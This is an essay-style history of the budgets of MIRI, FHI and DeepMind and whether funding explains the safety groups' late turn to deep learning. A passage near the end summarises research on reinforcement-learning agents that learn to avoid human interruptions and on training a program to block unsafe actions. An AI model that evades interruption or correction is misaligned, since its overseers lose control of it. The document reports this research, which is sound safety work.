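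Training costs have since risen. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the cost of training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at about $170 million, more than 100,000 times the price of the two cards.

### A cluster for $20,000

The next well-known attempt to make large networks cheap to train came from Stanford. In 2012, Andrew Ng and colleagues at Google had used 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines to train a network on unlabelled YouTube images until parts of it responded to cats and human faces. The following year Ng, back at Stanford, co-authored *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013), which described a much cheaper method. The team trained a network with a billion weights on three machines in a couple of days. "COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing, meaning a small supercomputer built from parts anyone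 can buy.

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates and colleagues combined two ways to get more computing power. They added machines, as Google had done, and used graphics cards to get more from each one. They filled each machine with cards, divided the neural network among them and joined the machines with Infiniband, a much faster connection than an office network. With 16 machines, they could train a neural network with more than 11 billion weights.

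The Register (2013) reported, citing *Wired*, that Google's equipment had cost around $1 million and the new system around $20,000. The $20,000 was probably the price of the three-machine system, which would put the full 16-machine cluster at about $107,000. The article implies that $20,000 covered all 16 machines, which is almost certainly wrong. Each machine had four GTX 680 cards, which Nvidia had launched at $499 in 2012, so the 64 cards alone would have cost nearly $32,000.

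| System | Equipment | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network, 2012 | 2 graphics cards | $1,000–$1,200 |
| Coates and colleagues, 1 billion weights | 3 machines with 12 cards | $20,000 |
| Coates and colleagues, 11 billion weights | 16 machines with 64 cards | $107,000, estimated |
| Google's network, 2012 | 1,000 machines | $1 million |

MIRI could have afforded even the $107,000, since it ended 2013 with almost $1.8 million in reserves. But the cards were difficult to use together. If some must wait for data from others, most of the machine sits idle, so someone has to write software that keeps them all busy. The team included Bryan Catanzaro, a specialist at Nvidia, which benefited whenever someone showed that its cards could replace a room full of ordinary computers. The 64 cards could also draw over 12 kilowatts, about as much as eight electric heaters, which a university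 machine room could supply easily but most small offices could not.

Krizhevsky's network was much smaller than the Stanford and Google networks but had more influence on the field. He trained it with labelled photographs, and it clearly beat its competitors at a task other researchers cared about.

### An ordinary government grant

Most university groups in the United States relied on less money than Hinton's programme had. In the early 2010s, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main government funder of basic computing research, offered "small" project grants of up to $500,000 over at most three years. A professor who received the full amount over three years had about $167,000 a year.

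After overheads at 55 per cent of direct costs, about $107,500 a year of that remained for research. This could pay for one graduate student at $70,000, with $37,500 left for part of the professor's summer salary, travel and a few computers. The group could have bought a pair of cards like Krizhevsky's every year without much trouble.

The NSF treats research as part of a professor's normal job, so it usually pays no more than two months of the professor's salary a year. The university pays the rest, in return for teaching as well as research. It may also support the student in some years through teaching work or a fellowship. The student does much of the programming, for far less than a company would pay someone with the same skills. A professor with several such grants could therefore run a group of five or six people, even though no single grant came close to covering the group's cost.

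British grants also left universities to pay part of the cost. At the full economic cost used earlier, a researcher cost £270,000 over three years. A research council usually paid 80% of that, and the university had to pay the remaining £54,000.

MIRI spent roughly $400,000 per person-year of core research in 2014 and 2015, enough to cover two American grants of the maximum size for a year, with money left over. This comparison makes MIRI look more wasteful than it was, because it had no university to share its costs. The NSF also rejected most proposals in computing, and a professor could spend weeks on an application that failed. Someone trying to start a neural network group outside a university would have had to raise the salaries first and then compete for these grants.

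### DeepMind before Google

DeepMind was a business, but it is the closest comparison to the safety groups in period and supporters. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general AI, and they found their first large investor through the Singularity Institute. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel.

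Hassabis later said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley. The founders persuaded him to let them stay in London. According to *Two great recent startup stories* (2025), a post on the website Startup-Book, DeepMind raised £2 million in February 2011, £15 million between December 2011 and February 2012, and £25 million in 2013. That is about $66 million in all.

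British law let a small company file only a balance sheet and some notes, so DeepMind's staff costs before the sale are not public. Its total spending can be estimated from the cash it had left. The estimates in the table are based on the assumption that investors had paid the full £42 million by the end of 2013 and that the company had no other significant income.

| Period | Raised in the period | Cash at the end | Spent, estimated | Rate per year |
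|---|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2011 | £2 million | – | £0.35 million | £0.35 million |
| October 2011 to December 2012 | £15 million | £13.7 million | £2.9 million | £2.4 million |
| 2013 | £25 million | £32.0 million | £6.7 million | £6.7 million |

The first estimate comes from the £293,373 loss and £70,576 of equipment that DeepMind reported in its first accounts. The table's total of just under £10 million in spending agrees fairly well with DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014). The company had net assets of £32.5 million at the end of 2013, which implies total losses of about £9.5 million. Equipment explains much of the difference, because buying it uses cash but leaves the company with something of value.

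In its first year, DeepMind spent about $560,000, less than the Singularity Institute spent in 2010. In 2013 it spent about $10.5 million, fifteen times as much as MIRI. Most of the growth must have been in staff, because equipment and other fixed assets bought in the fifteen months to December 2012 came to £449,991, only about 15 per cent of DeepMind's estimated spending. It still had fewer than 100 people at the time of the sale, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. If it had 50 on average in 2013, its total spending came to about £134,000 per person, compared with FHI's £77,000 for a researcher the following year.

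DeepMind got its first famous result in December 2013. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" described a deep network that learned seven old video games from the screen image and the score. For each possible joystick move, the network estimated the points that would follow, and it improved these estimates by playing, without being told the rules. It did better than earlier methods on six of the games and better than an expert human player on three. By then the company had spent about $15 million, so even this fairly small experiment depended on much more money than the safety groups had.

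### Why DeepMind sold

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, attributes the sale to growing money problems. Thiel had been happy to back an unfashionable idea in 2010, but by late 2012 he thought the company was too expensive and too mainstream to invest in again. Hassabis also disliked spending his time raising money.

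Yet the company had £32 million in cash a few weeks before the sale, enough for almost five years at its 2013 rate of spending. But it wanted to spend much more. DeepMind's *Audited Financial Statements* give administrative expenses of £38.2 million for 2014 and £54.2 million for 2015. At the 2014 rate, its cash would have lasted ten months. *Two great recent startup stories* points out that DeepMind also wanted Google's data and computers, and needed more money to recruit and keep scientists.

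Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* (2017) puts DeepMind's staff and related costs at £44.2 million in 2015 and £104.7 million in 2016. These figures include travel, software and office hardware, and probably shares given to employees, so they overstate pay. If DeepMind averaged 200 to 300 people in 2015, it spent about £150,000 to £220,000 on each, two to three times the cost of an FHI researcher in 2014. A separate management fee, £41.1 million in 2016, covered buildings and running computer systems. In October 2015, when DeepMind's budget was already far larger than MIRI's or FHI's, its program AlphaGo became the first to beat a professional at the full game of Go without a head start.

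### The same people's investments and gifts

Three of DeepMind's investors also gave money to reduce the risks of AI. The table shows what each stake was worth at the sale, assuming every share had the same value and using 2014 exchange rates. It does not show what the investors paid.

| Person | Share of DeepMind | Value at the sale | Gifts for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | 27.4%, through his fund | About $180 million | $1,627,000 to the Singularity Institute and MIRI |
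| Elon Musk | 3.1% | About $20 million | $10 million pledged to FLI |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1%, through his fund | About $7 million | $1,085,447 to MIRI by November 2021 |

Pulse counted the shares held by Thiel's Founders Fund and Musk's trust, and valued the fund's stake at $164 million, based on a price of $600 million for the company. The fund owned more than any one of the three founders but less than their combined stake of almost 31 per cent. The article's opening wrongly claims that it owned more than all three combined.

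The sum Thiel's fund invested is less certain than the value of its stake. If the fund stopped investing before the 2013 round, it put in less than the £17 million (about $27 million) raised in the first two rounds, because other investors paid part of that. The stake was worth about 110 times the total his foundation gave to the Singularity Institute and MIRI.

That ratio is a poor measure of what Thiel thought of the two organisations. The fund managed other people's money and had to seek a profit for them, while his gifts came from a foundation and could never earn anything. Losing the whole investment also probably seemed likely in 2011. Musk's stake was worth only about twice his later pledge for AI safety, although he made the pledge in 2015, when the danger was much better known.

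Tallinn had closer ties to both DeepMind and MIRI than the others did. He sat on DeepMind's board from December 2011 until the sale, while also giving to the Singularity Institute and MIRI. He did not take part in the first funding round, but his fund invested in the next two. If the stake was worth $7 million, it was more than six times his recorded gifts to MIRI.

The safety groups could not have raised money in the same way. MIRI is a charity and has no shares to sell, and FHI belonged to a university. Either could have helped start a company, as Oxford academics often do, but investors would have wanted the company to develop a product or find a buyer.

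## What the budgets could have supported

In the years with the best records, MIRI and FHI each had about $1 million a year, but on very different terms.

| | Singularity Institute and MIRI, 2010–2015 | FHI, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per year | $1.04 million | $0.8–1.0 million |
| Researchers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 10 |
| Largest funder's share of income | 8–18% | 50–60% |
| Restricted share of income | About 10% | Over 80% in 2014 |

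The table shows FHI's average income as its spending because FHI saved very little. MIRI's largest donor over the six years was either Jed McCaleb, who gave 8 per cent of its revenue, or Peter Thiel's foundation. The foundation's share would be 18 per cent if all its gifts except those of 2006 and 2007 fell within the six years. FHI's largest funder was the Martin School.

The restricted shares of the two budgets are rough estimates. MIRI's consists of the $681,566 in restricted reserves on its 2014 tax return and its 2015 money from FLI. FHI's consists of the Martin School and Amlin projects that paid for most of its work in 2014. The Amlin project, which was further from AI than the Martin School one, supplied 25 to 31 per cent of FHI's income over the five years.

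FHI employed more researchers than MIRI on slightly less money, but MIRI was much freer to change what its researchers did.

### Three ways to spend a year's money

MIRI spent $947,787 in 2014. Management and fundraising took $529,276 of this, which left $418,511 for programmes. With the same managers, offices and lawyers, MIRI could have spent all the programme money on mathematical theory, on a small deep learning group, or on grants to university students.

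In the table below, the cost of each researcher is their salary plus 25 per cent for payroll taxes, benefits and travel. MIRI's taxes and benefits came to only 13 per cent of pay in 2014, but a group competing with companies for researchers would have had to offer better benefits. The 25 per cent excludes rent, which is already in the fixed costs.

The lowest salary, $70,000, is close to what Luke Muehlhauser earned as executive director. The middle one, $130,000, is about what MIRI paid the engineer Nick Tarleton in 2019, which ProPublica lists as $128,333. The highest, $240,000, means a full cost of $300,000, which is within the range estimated earlier for DeepMind's staff in 2015. The last two are a little high for 2014, because pay in the field was rising.

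The theory programme includes $20,000 for a workshop, about what MIRI spent on conferences that year. The deep learning group has $25,000 for computing, made up of $20,000 for a three-machine system like Stanford's and $5,000 for electricity and repairs. Each student costs $70,000 a year, plus the 15 per cent overheads that FLI allowed.

| Salary | Theory researchers | Deep learning researchers | Graduate students |
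|---|---|---|---|
| $70,000 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| $130,000 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| $240,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The first two columns are nearly the same because a year of computing cost about as much as a workshop. Doubling the computing budget would have cut the deep learning group by 6 per cent, while doubling researchers' pay would have halved it. Even Stanford's 16-machine cluster, at about $107,000 plus $16,000 for electricity, would have left enough for three researchers at charity pay or one at industry pay.

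A shortage of researchers limited theoretical work more than a shortage of money did. MIRI got about two and a half person-years of core research in 2014, when its programme budget could have paid for four and a half. Part of the difference went to other work. In the same tax return, MIRI lists 54 interviews with experts, 15 strategic analyses, and five papers or chapters on AI strategy. But even without that work, MIRI had too few researchers that year to fill all the posts it could have paid for.

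A deep learning group would have needed an experienced leader. MIRI could have hired four or five recent graduates at charity salaries, but nobody on its staff could have taught them as Geoffrey Hinton taught Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. An experienced researcher at $300,000, a junior one at $87,500 and $25,000 for computers would have cost $412,500. That was almost the whole programme budget, so MIRI would have had to give up its mathematics research to fund a group of two.

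MIRI could more easily have added one junior researcher with two graphics cards to its team. That would have cost about $90,000, a little under a tenth of its spending. The researcher could have studied the altered images that fool neural networks, as Fuxin Li later did on about $41,000 a year. But Li worked in a university laboratory, and a beginner working alone at MIRI would probably have made slower progress.

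Grants for doctoral students would not have had to match industry pay, because universities set what students earn. But a doctorate takes years, and supporting five students for five years would have cost about $2 million. That was nearly all the reserves MIRI reported at the end of 2014, and donors had restricted almost a third of those. At a university that insisted on overheads of 55 per cent, the same yearly budget would have paid for fewer than four students. MIRI would also have needed professors to supervise them, and few professors wanted to supervise work on AI safety before the Puerto Rico conference in 2015.

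FHI had much less room in its budget. The £100,000 it could spend freely in April 2014 would have paid for one researcher for a year at £77,000, leaving £23,000 for computers, which is plenty for one person. But FHI needed enough money for a two-year post, £154,000, before it could safely advertise one. It could have started a deep learning project only by finding a new funder or reassigning someone it already employed.

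### What MIRI planned to do with more

In the summer of 2015, when MIRI had three researchers and two more about to start, it published an account of what it could do at five levels of fundraising (Soares, 2015).

| Amount raised | Research team | Other plans |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 6 to 8 people | Keep a year's expenses in reserve |
| $500,000 | About 10 people | Hire one or two type theorists; invite visiting scholars |
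| $1.5 million | Grow as fast as sustainable | Hire a full-time recruiter; offer competitive salaries |
| $3 million | Experiment with how the team works | Better equipment, conferences, programming tournaments, larger reserves |
| $6 million | Start a second team | Try another approach to AI safety |

MIRI first wanted type theorists, who study a branch of logic that programmers can use to write software a computer can check for errors. In MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015), Soares explained that existing languages based on type theory could not fully describe and check programs written in themselves. With better tools, MIRI could study programs that reason about similar programs as working code, "as opposed to equations on whiteboards". This would have brought its research closer to software, but not to machine learning.

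Hosting visiting scholars was a cheap way to involve universities. MIRI would pay professors over the summer, when many American universities do not, and work with them on shared interests. MIRI thought the scheme might grow into direct support for graduate students and professors, but only with much more time and money.

MIRI also said it could not soon grow much beyond ten researchers without a major increase in recruiting. Until then it had mostly waited for mathematicians and computer scientists to find it. MIRI's *Target 3* (2015) lists what active recruiting would require: a technically able recruiter, seminars at Berkeley, talks at universities such as MIT and Stanford, and better pay. MIRI had already lost potential researchers who wanted to support a family on one income, or who felt they should earn as much as their peers.

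MIRI wanted to hold twelve months' expenses in reserve, so each hire required more money than the salary alone. A researcher who cost $87,500 a year required $175,000 at the start, half to spend and half to save. At that rate, $250,000 would have paid for one new researcher and part of another. MIRI promised one to three hires, so it was allowing for either very low pay or further donations later in the year.

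The drive raised $631,957, well past the second target, but MIRI still fell short of the team of ten, with six full-time researchers the following January and seven research staff that autumn. It spent $1.76 million in 2016, slightly less than it had planned.

That plan was for $1,825,000, which MIRI (2015) divided as follows in its winter appeal:

| Planned spending for 2016 | Amount |
|---|---|
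| Existing research staff and contractors | $700,000 |
| New research staff | $150,000 |
| Administrative staff | $475,000 |
| Research events | $250,000 |
| Office rent and other business costs | $250,000 |
| Total | $1,825,000 |

Research pay comes to 47 per cent. MIRI said its administrative and business costs would not need to grow much with the team, so additional researchers would be cheaper than the first ones. This is a partial defence of its high cost per researcher in 2014 and 2015, when it was paying for an office and managers that could serve a larger group.

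MIRI did not mention neural networks in any of its five funding targets. Even the $6 million plan, more than nine times what the drive raised, promised only a second team with a different approach, which might not have been machine learning. In December MIRI again put the cost of branching out from its existing agenda at $6 million. These targets were part of an appeal to donors and were not binding, but they are a fair guide to priorities. MIRI put more theorists, type theory, recruiters, better pay and larger reserves ahead of another approach.

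### Does money explain the late turn?

Pay is the strongest reason to think that it does. At industry rates, MIRI's entire programme budget for 2014 would have paid for one and a third employees. If even mathematicians were turning MIRI down over salaries, it had little hope of hiring people whom Google was paying millions to acquire. MIRI offered interesting work and freedom from teaching, but Google could offer interesting work too, with far more data and computing power.

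How long the funding lasted also mattered. A researcher who moves into a new field may publish nothing good for two years. Hinton's Canadian programme had at least four years between renewals. The Singularity Institute often had only a few months' money, and FHI relied on successive project grants. An employer with such short-term funding has good reason to let people continue with work they already know how to do.

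Small teams are slow to diversify. When MIRI had three researchers, moving one to neural networks would have taken a third of its effort from an agenda it believed in. It took up machine learning only after the team had doubled. The three people who made the change in 2016, Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, had all joined the year before. Money seems to have changed the agenda indirectly, by paying for growth that brought in researchers with other interests.

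But MIRI already had much of the money for that growth. In its July 2015 appeal, MIRI credited donations and grants from "the last few years" with paying for Taylor and the researcher due to start after her. The largest of those gifts, McCaleb's, came in 2013. If money had been the only obstacle, MIRI could have hired them a year or more earlier, but it spent that time finding people and learning how to recruit them.

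The reserves also weaken the argument, but less than their size suggests. The Singularity Institute and MIRI saved $1.8 million between 2010 and 2015, or 22 per cent of their revenue. At the end of 2014 MIRI had about $2 million in unrestricted funds, including an accounting adjustment it was spreading over four years. After setting aside a year's expenses at the 2014 rate, it had about $1.05 million left. A deep learning group of two people on $130,000 each, with computers, would have cost $350,000 a year, so the remaining money could have paid for three years.

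But MIRI intended to grow. If it set aside a year's expenses at the 2015 rate instead, it had just under $350,000 left, enough to fund the same group for one year. So MIRI could have afforded deep learning research, but only by giving up some of its planned growth in mathematics, which it chose not to do.

Little of the money behind these organisations' largest other activities could have been moved to neural network research. The Singularity Summits probably came close to breaking even, so cancelling them would have freed staff time but almost no cash, and FHI could not have spent Amlin's money on neural networks. Unrestricted spending is a better guide to what they could have supported. In 2015 MIRI spent $309,926 on conferences and meetings, slightly more than an experienced machine learning researcher would have cost at industry rates. Those events helped it find theorists, but it could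 have used some of the money to meet people who trained neural networks.

FHI had a better reason than MIRI for not hiring in machine learning, because it could spend so little of its money freely. Yet even its 2014 plans for an extra £3 million included nobody in the field. When asked what they would do with more money, both organisations wanted more of roughly what they already had. The simplest explanation is that they did not expect deep learning to matter as much as it did.

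Before 2012, researchers disputed whether deep networks would ever do much beyond a few tasks. Sandberg writes that progress in machine learning during the 2010s surprised even people in the field. An extra million dollars for the Singularity Institute in 2007 would probably have paid for more essays, more theory and a larger OpenCog.

Both groups had unusual early warning because they knew people at DeepMind, which was betting on learning systems before the ImageNet result. But in 2011 DeepMind had no results to show them, and its founders had found the company hard to explain to investors. The warning justified a conversation or a visit, but perhaps not a new research programme.

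The delay that needs explaining therefore runs from about the end of 2012 to 2016. MIRI was no longer poor in those years, and FHI had a growing staff, though little money to spare. Neither could have built a leading deep learning laboratory, but either could have had one person learn the methods, train some small networks and report back for less than MIRI spent on legal fees. Lack of money explains why neither had a strong deep learning group in those years, but what their researchers believed better explains why neither made even a small attempt.

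There was a respectable case for that belief. MIRI's researchers thought that people would learn little from testing an unsafe reasoner until they understood what a safe one would look like. If powerful AI was decades away, it might also have had little in common with the systems of 2013, so a study of their faults could have become outdated, as some of it probably would have. The objection is that MIRI put almost all its research into one approach when a small study of existing systems would have cost little.

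### MIRI after 2016

Open Philanthropy's arrival is a rough test of whether money had been the main obstacle to research on deep learning. If it had been, that research should have grown soon after the money came.

MIRI began its turn to machine learning a few months before Open Philanthropy made its first grant. On 4 May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that LaVictoire, Critch and Taylor, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on a machine learning agenda for at least the next year. MIRI had raised nowhere near the $6 million it had asked for to try a new approach. The evidence had changed more than the budget, since DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that March.

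The new agenda changed what MIRI studied more than how it worked. In its newsletter that month, MIRI (2016) said it would look for ways to specify goals and guard against errors in "neural-network-inspired systems". The July announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), describes eight research areas. One was mild optimisation, or designing a system that stops when it has done a job well enough. A robot told to fill a bucket could flood the room by continuing to pour, just to raise its confidence that the bucket is full from 99 to 99.9 per cent. The researchers mostly studied such problems on paper, so they needed no more equipment than before.

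Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead. The larger grant would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, which works out at $250,000 to $375,000 a year for each, close to the industry rate in the worked example. MIRI received much more money in 2017, as the ProPublica figures show.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
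| Revenue | $1,659,357 | $2,358,852 | $5,937,897 | $5,708,399 |
| Expenses | $1,652,563 | $1,764,736 | $2,123,167 | $3,660,550 |
| Net assets at year end | $2,256,838 | $3,103,359 | $7,646,931 | $8,905,891 |

Open Philanthropy's new three-year grant gave MIRI $1.25 million in 2017, about a fifth of that year's contributions. Another donor gave $1.01 million. MIRI's revenue in 2017 was three and a half times its 2015 level, but its spending was only 28 per cent higher. It saved 46 per cent of its revenue from 2016 to 2018, more than twice the share it had saved before.

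MIRI had planned to grow faster. In April 2017 it expected to spend between $2.1 million and $2.5 million that year. By December it had cut the estimate to $1.9 million, because more researchers had left than it expected and it had made fewer net additions. It ended up spending an amount at the bottom of the original range.

In 2017, its richest year so far, MIRI did not expand its machine learning agenda, and its work was closer to its old research than it had been the previous summer. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) still presented the agenda in February, but in December *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) described the institute's recent research as heavily focused on decision theory and related problems. MIRI now treated most of the machine learning agenda as part of its theoretical programme, under the question of how to delegate work safely to an AI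 system or a successor.

In the same update, MIRI announced a second change, for which money did matter. It wanted to run experiments and planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience. It offered excellent applicants "whatever salary they would need to work at MIRI". Two of the first engineers to join were Tarleton, who had been lead architect at a search startup, and Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google for four years.

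MIRI said it made the change because it had revised its view of how AI might develop and could now support a larger team. It also said engineers would be easier to find than theorists, because a theorist at MIRI had to choose and pursue problems with very little direction, while an engineer could help carry out an experiment that someone else had designed. MIRI's earlier difficulty in spending its money therefore came partly from the kind of research it did, since an experimental programme would have given it more posts to fill.

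Spending then rose faster than MIRI had forecast, reaching $3.66 million in 2018, against an estimate of $2.8 million, and $6.05 million in 2019. Wages for staff other than officers nearly quadrupled between 2015 and 2018. ProPublica lists pay of $428,513 in 2019 for one employee, programmer Edward Kmett, almost three times Yudkowsky's pay. MIRI could not have offered that much in 2014, when it would have used up the whole programme budget.

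More money let MIRI hire engineers at competitive pay, but it did not become a deep learning laboratory. It set many of the engineers to work on alternatives to deep learning, and said that part of the aim was to find foundations for AI that people could understand more easily. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the engineers' work involved neural networks, because MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep most of its new results private.

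### FHI after 2016

FHI had also begun to change before its first large grant from Open Philanthropy. In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI studied programs that learn by trial and error. If a person keeps interrupting such a program, it may learn to avoid the interruptions. For example, a robot that earns points for carrying boxes indoors and outdoors, but is brought inside whenever it rains, may learn to stay indoors because the interruptions make outdoor work seem less rewarding. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods do not have this problem and that a small change can fix others. The paper was mathematical, but it concerned methods DeepMind was using, and it built on Armstrong's earlier work on making an AI indifferent to a switch.

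In March 2017 FHI received £1,620,452. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to put £1 million into its reserves and use the rest for new staff, including Piers Millett, a specialist in biological risks. At FHI's 2014 costs, the remaining £620,000 would pay for about eight person-years.

The £1 million raised FHI's unrestricted reserves from £327,000 to £1.327 million, more than a year's spending. FHI could now offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant, or keep a researcher whose project had ended. It could not do this throughout the years when deep learning was rising.

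Open Philanthropy was pleased that some of FHI's recent hires had backgrounds in machine learning, though it still thought the institute's technical skill in the field was somewhat limited. These hires had joined before this grant, and FLI's awards had probably helped to pay for them, so funding contributed to the change in hiring, as did the rise of deep learning.

The same year, FHI's researchers ran experiments with deep networks. In "Trial without Error" (2017), William Saunders, Girish Sastry, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Owain Evans had a person watch a program learn to play Atari games and stop it from taking actions that would lead to a disaster. After about four hours of this, they trained a second program to do the blocking. It prevented all the disasters that were easy to recognise, but did less well with more complicated ones. The games were the same kind that DeepMind had used in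 2013, and a university group could easily have afforded the equipment.

FHI's next grant, which the Oxford Martin School announced in October 2018, was worth up to £13.3 million, more than three times what FHI's main funders had provided from 2005 to 2016. Only £6 million was a firm commitment at the start, and the rest was earmarked for recruiting staff. Technical AI safety was one of several purposes, which included AI governance, biosecurity and a training programme for young researchers. The grant would pay the full cost of study for up to eight graduate students.

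FHI grew mostly outside machine learning. Sandberg says the governance group, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe started in 2017, became the largest team. Its members studied competition between AI developers, China's AI industry and the malicious use of AI systems. FHI also expanded its work on biological risks. With about 40 people at its peak, it could have done more technical research than ever before, but it mainly expanded the policy and strategy work at which it was already strongest.

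Sandberg says the new unrestricted funding left FHI free to expand in the directions it thought most useful. That supports Bostrom's earlier complaint about academic grants. It also means FHI's choices reflect its own priorities more clearly, since it could no longer attribute them to a funder. But the philosophy faculty limited hiring, so FHI left a large part of the £13.3 million unspent.
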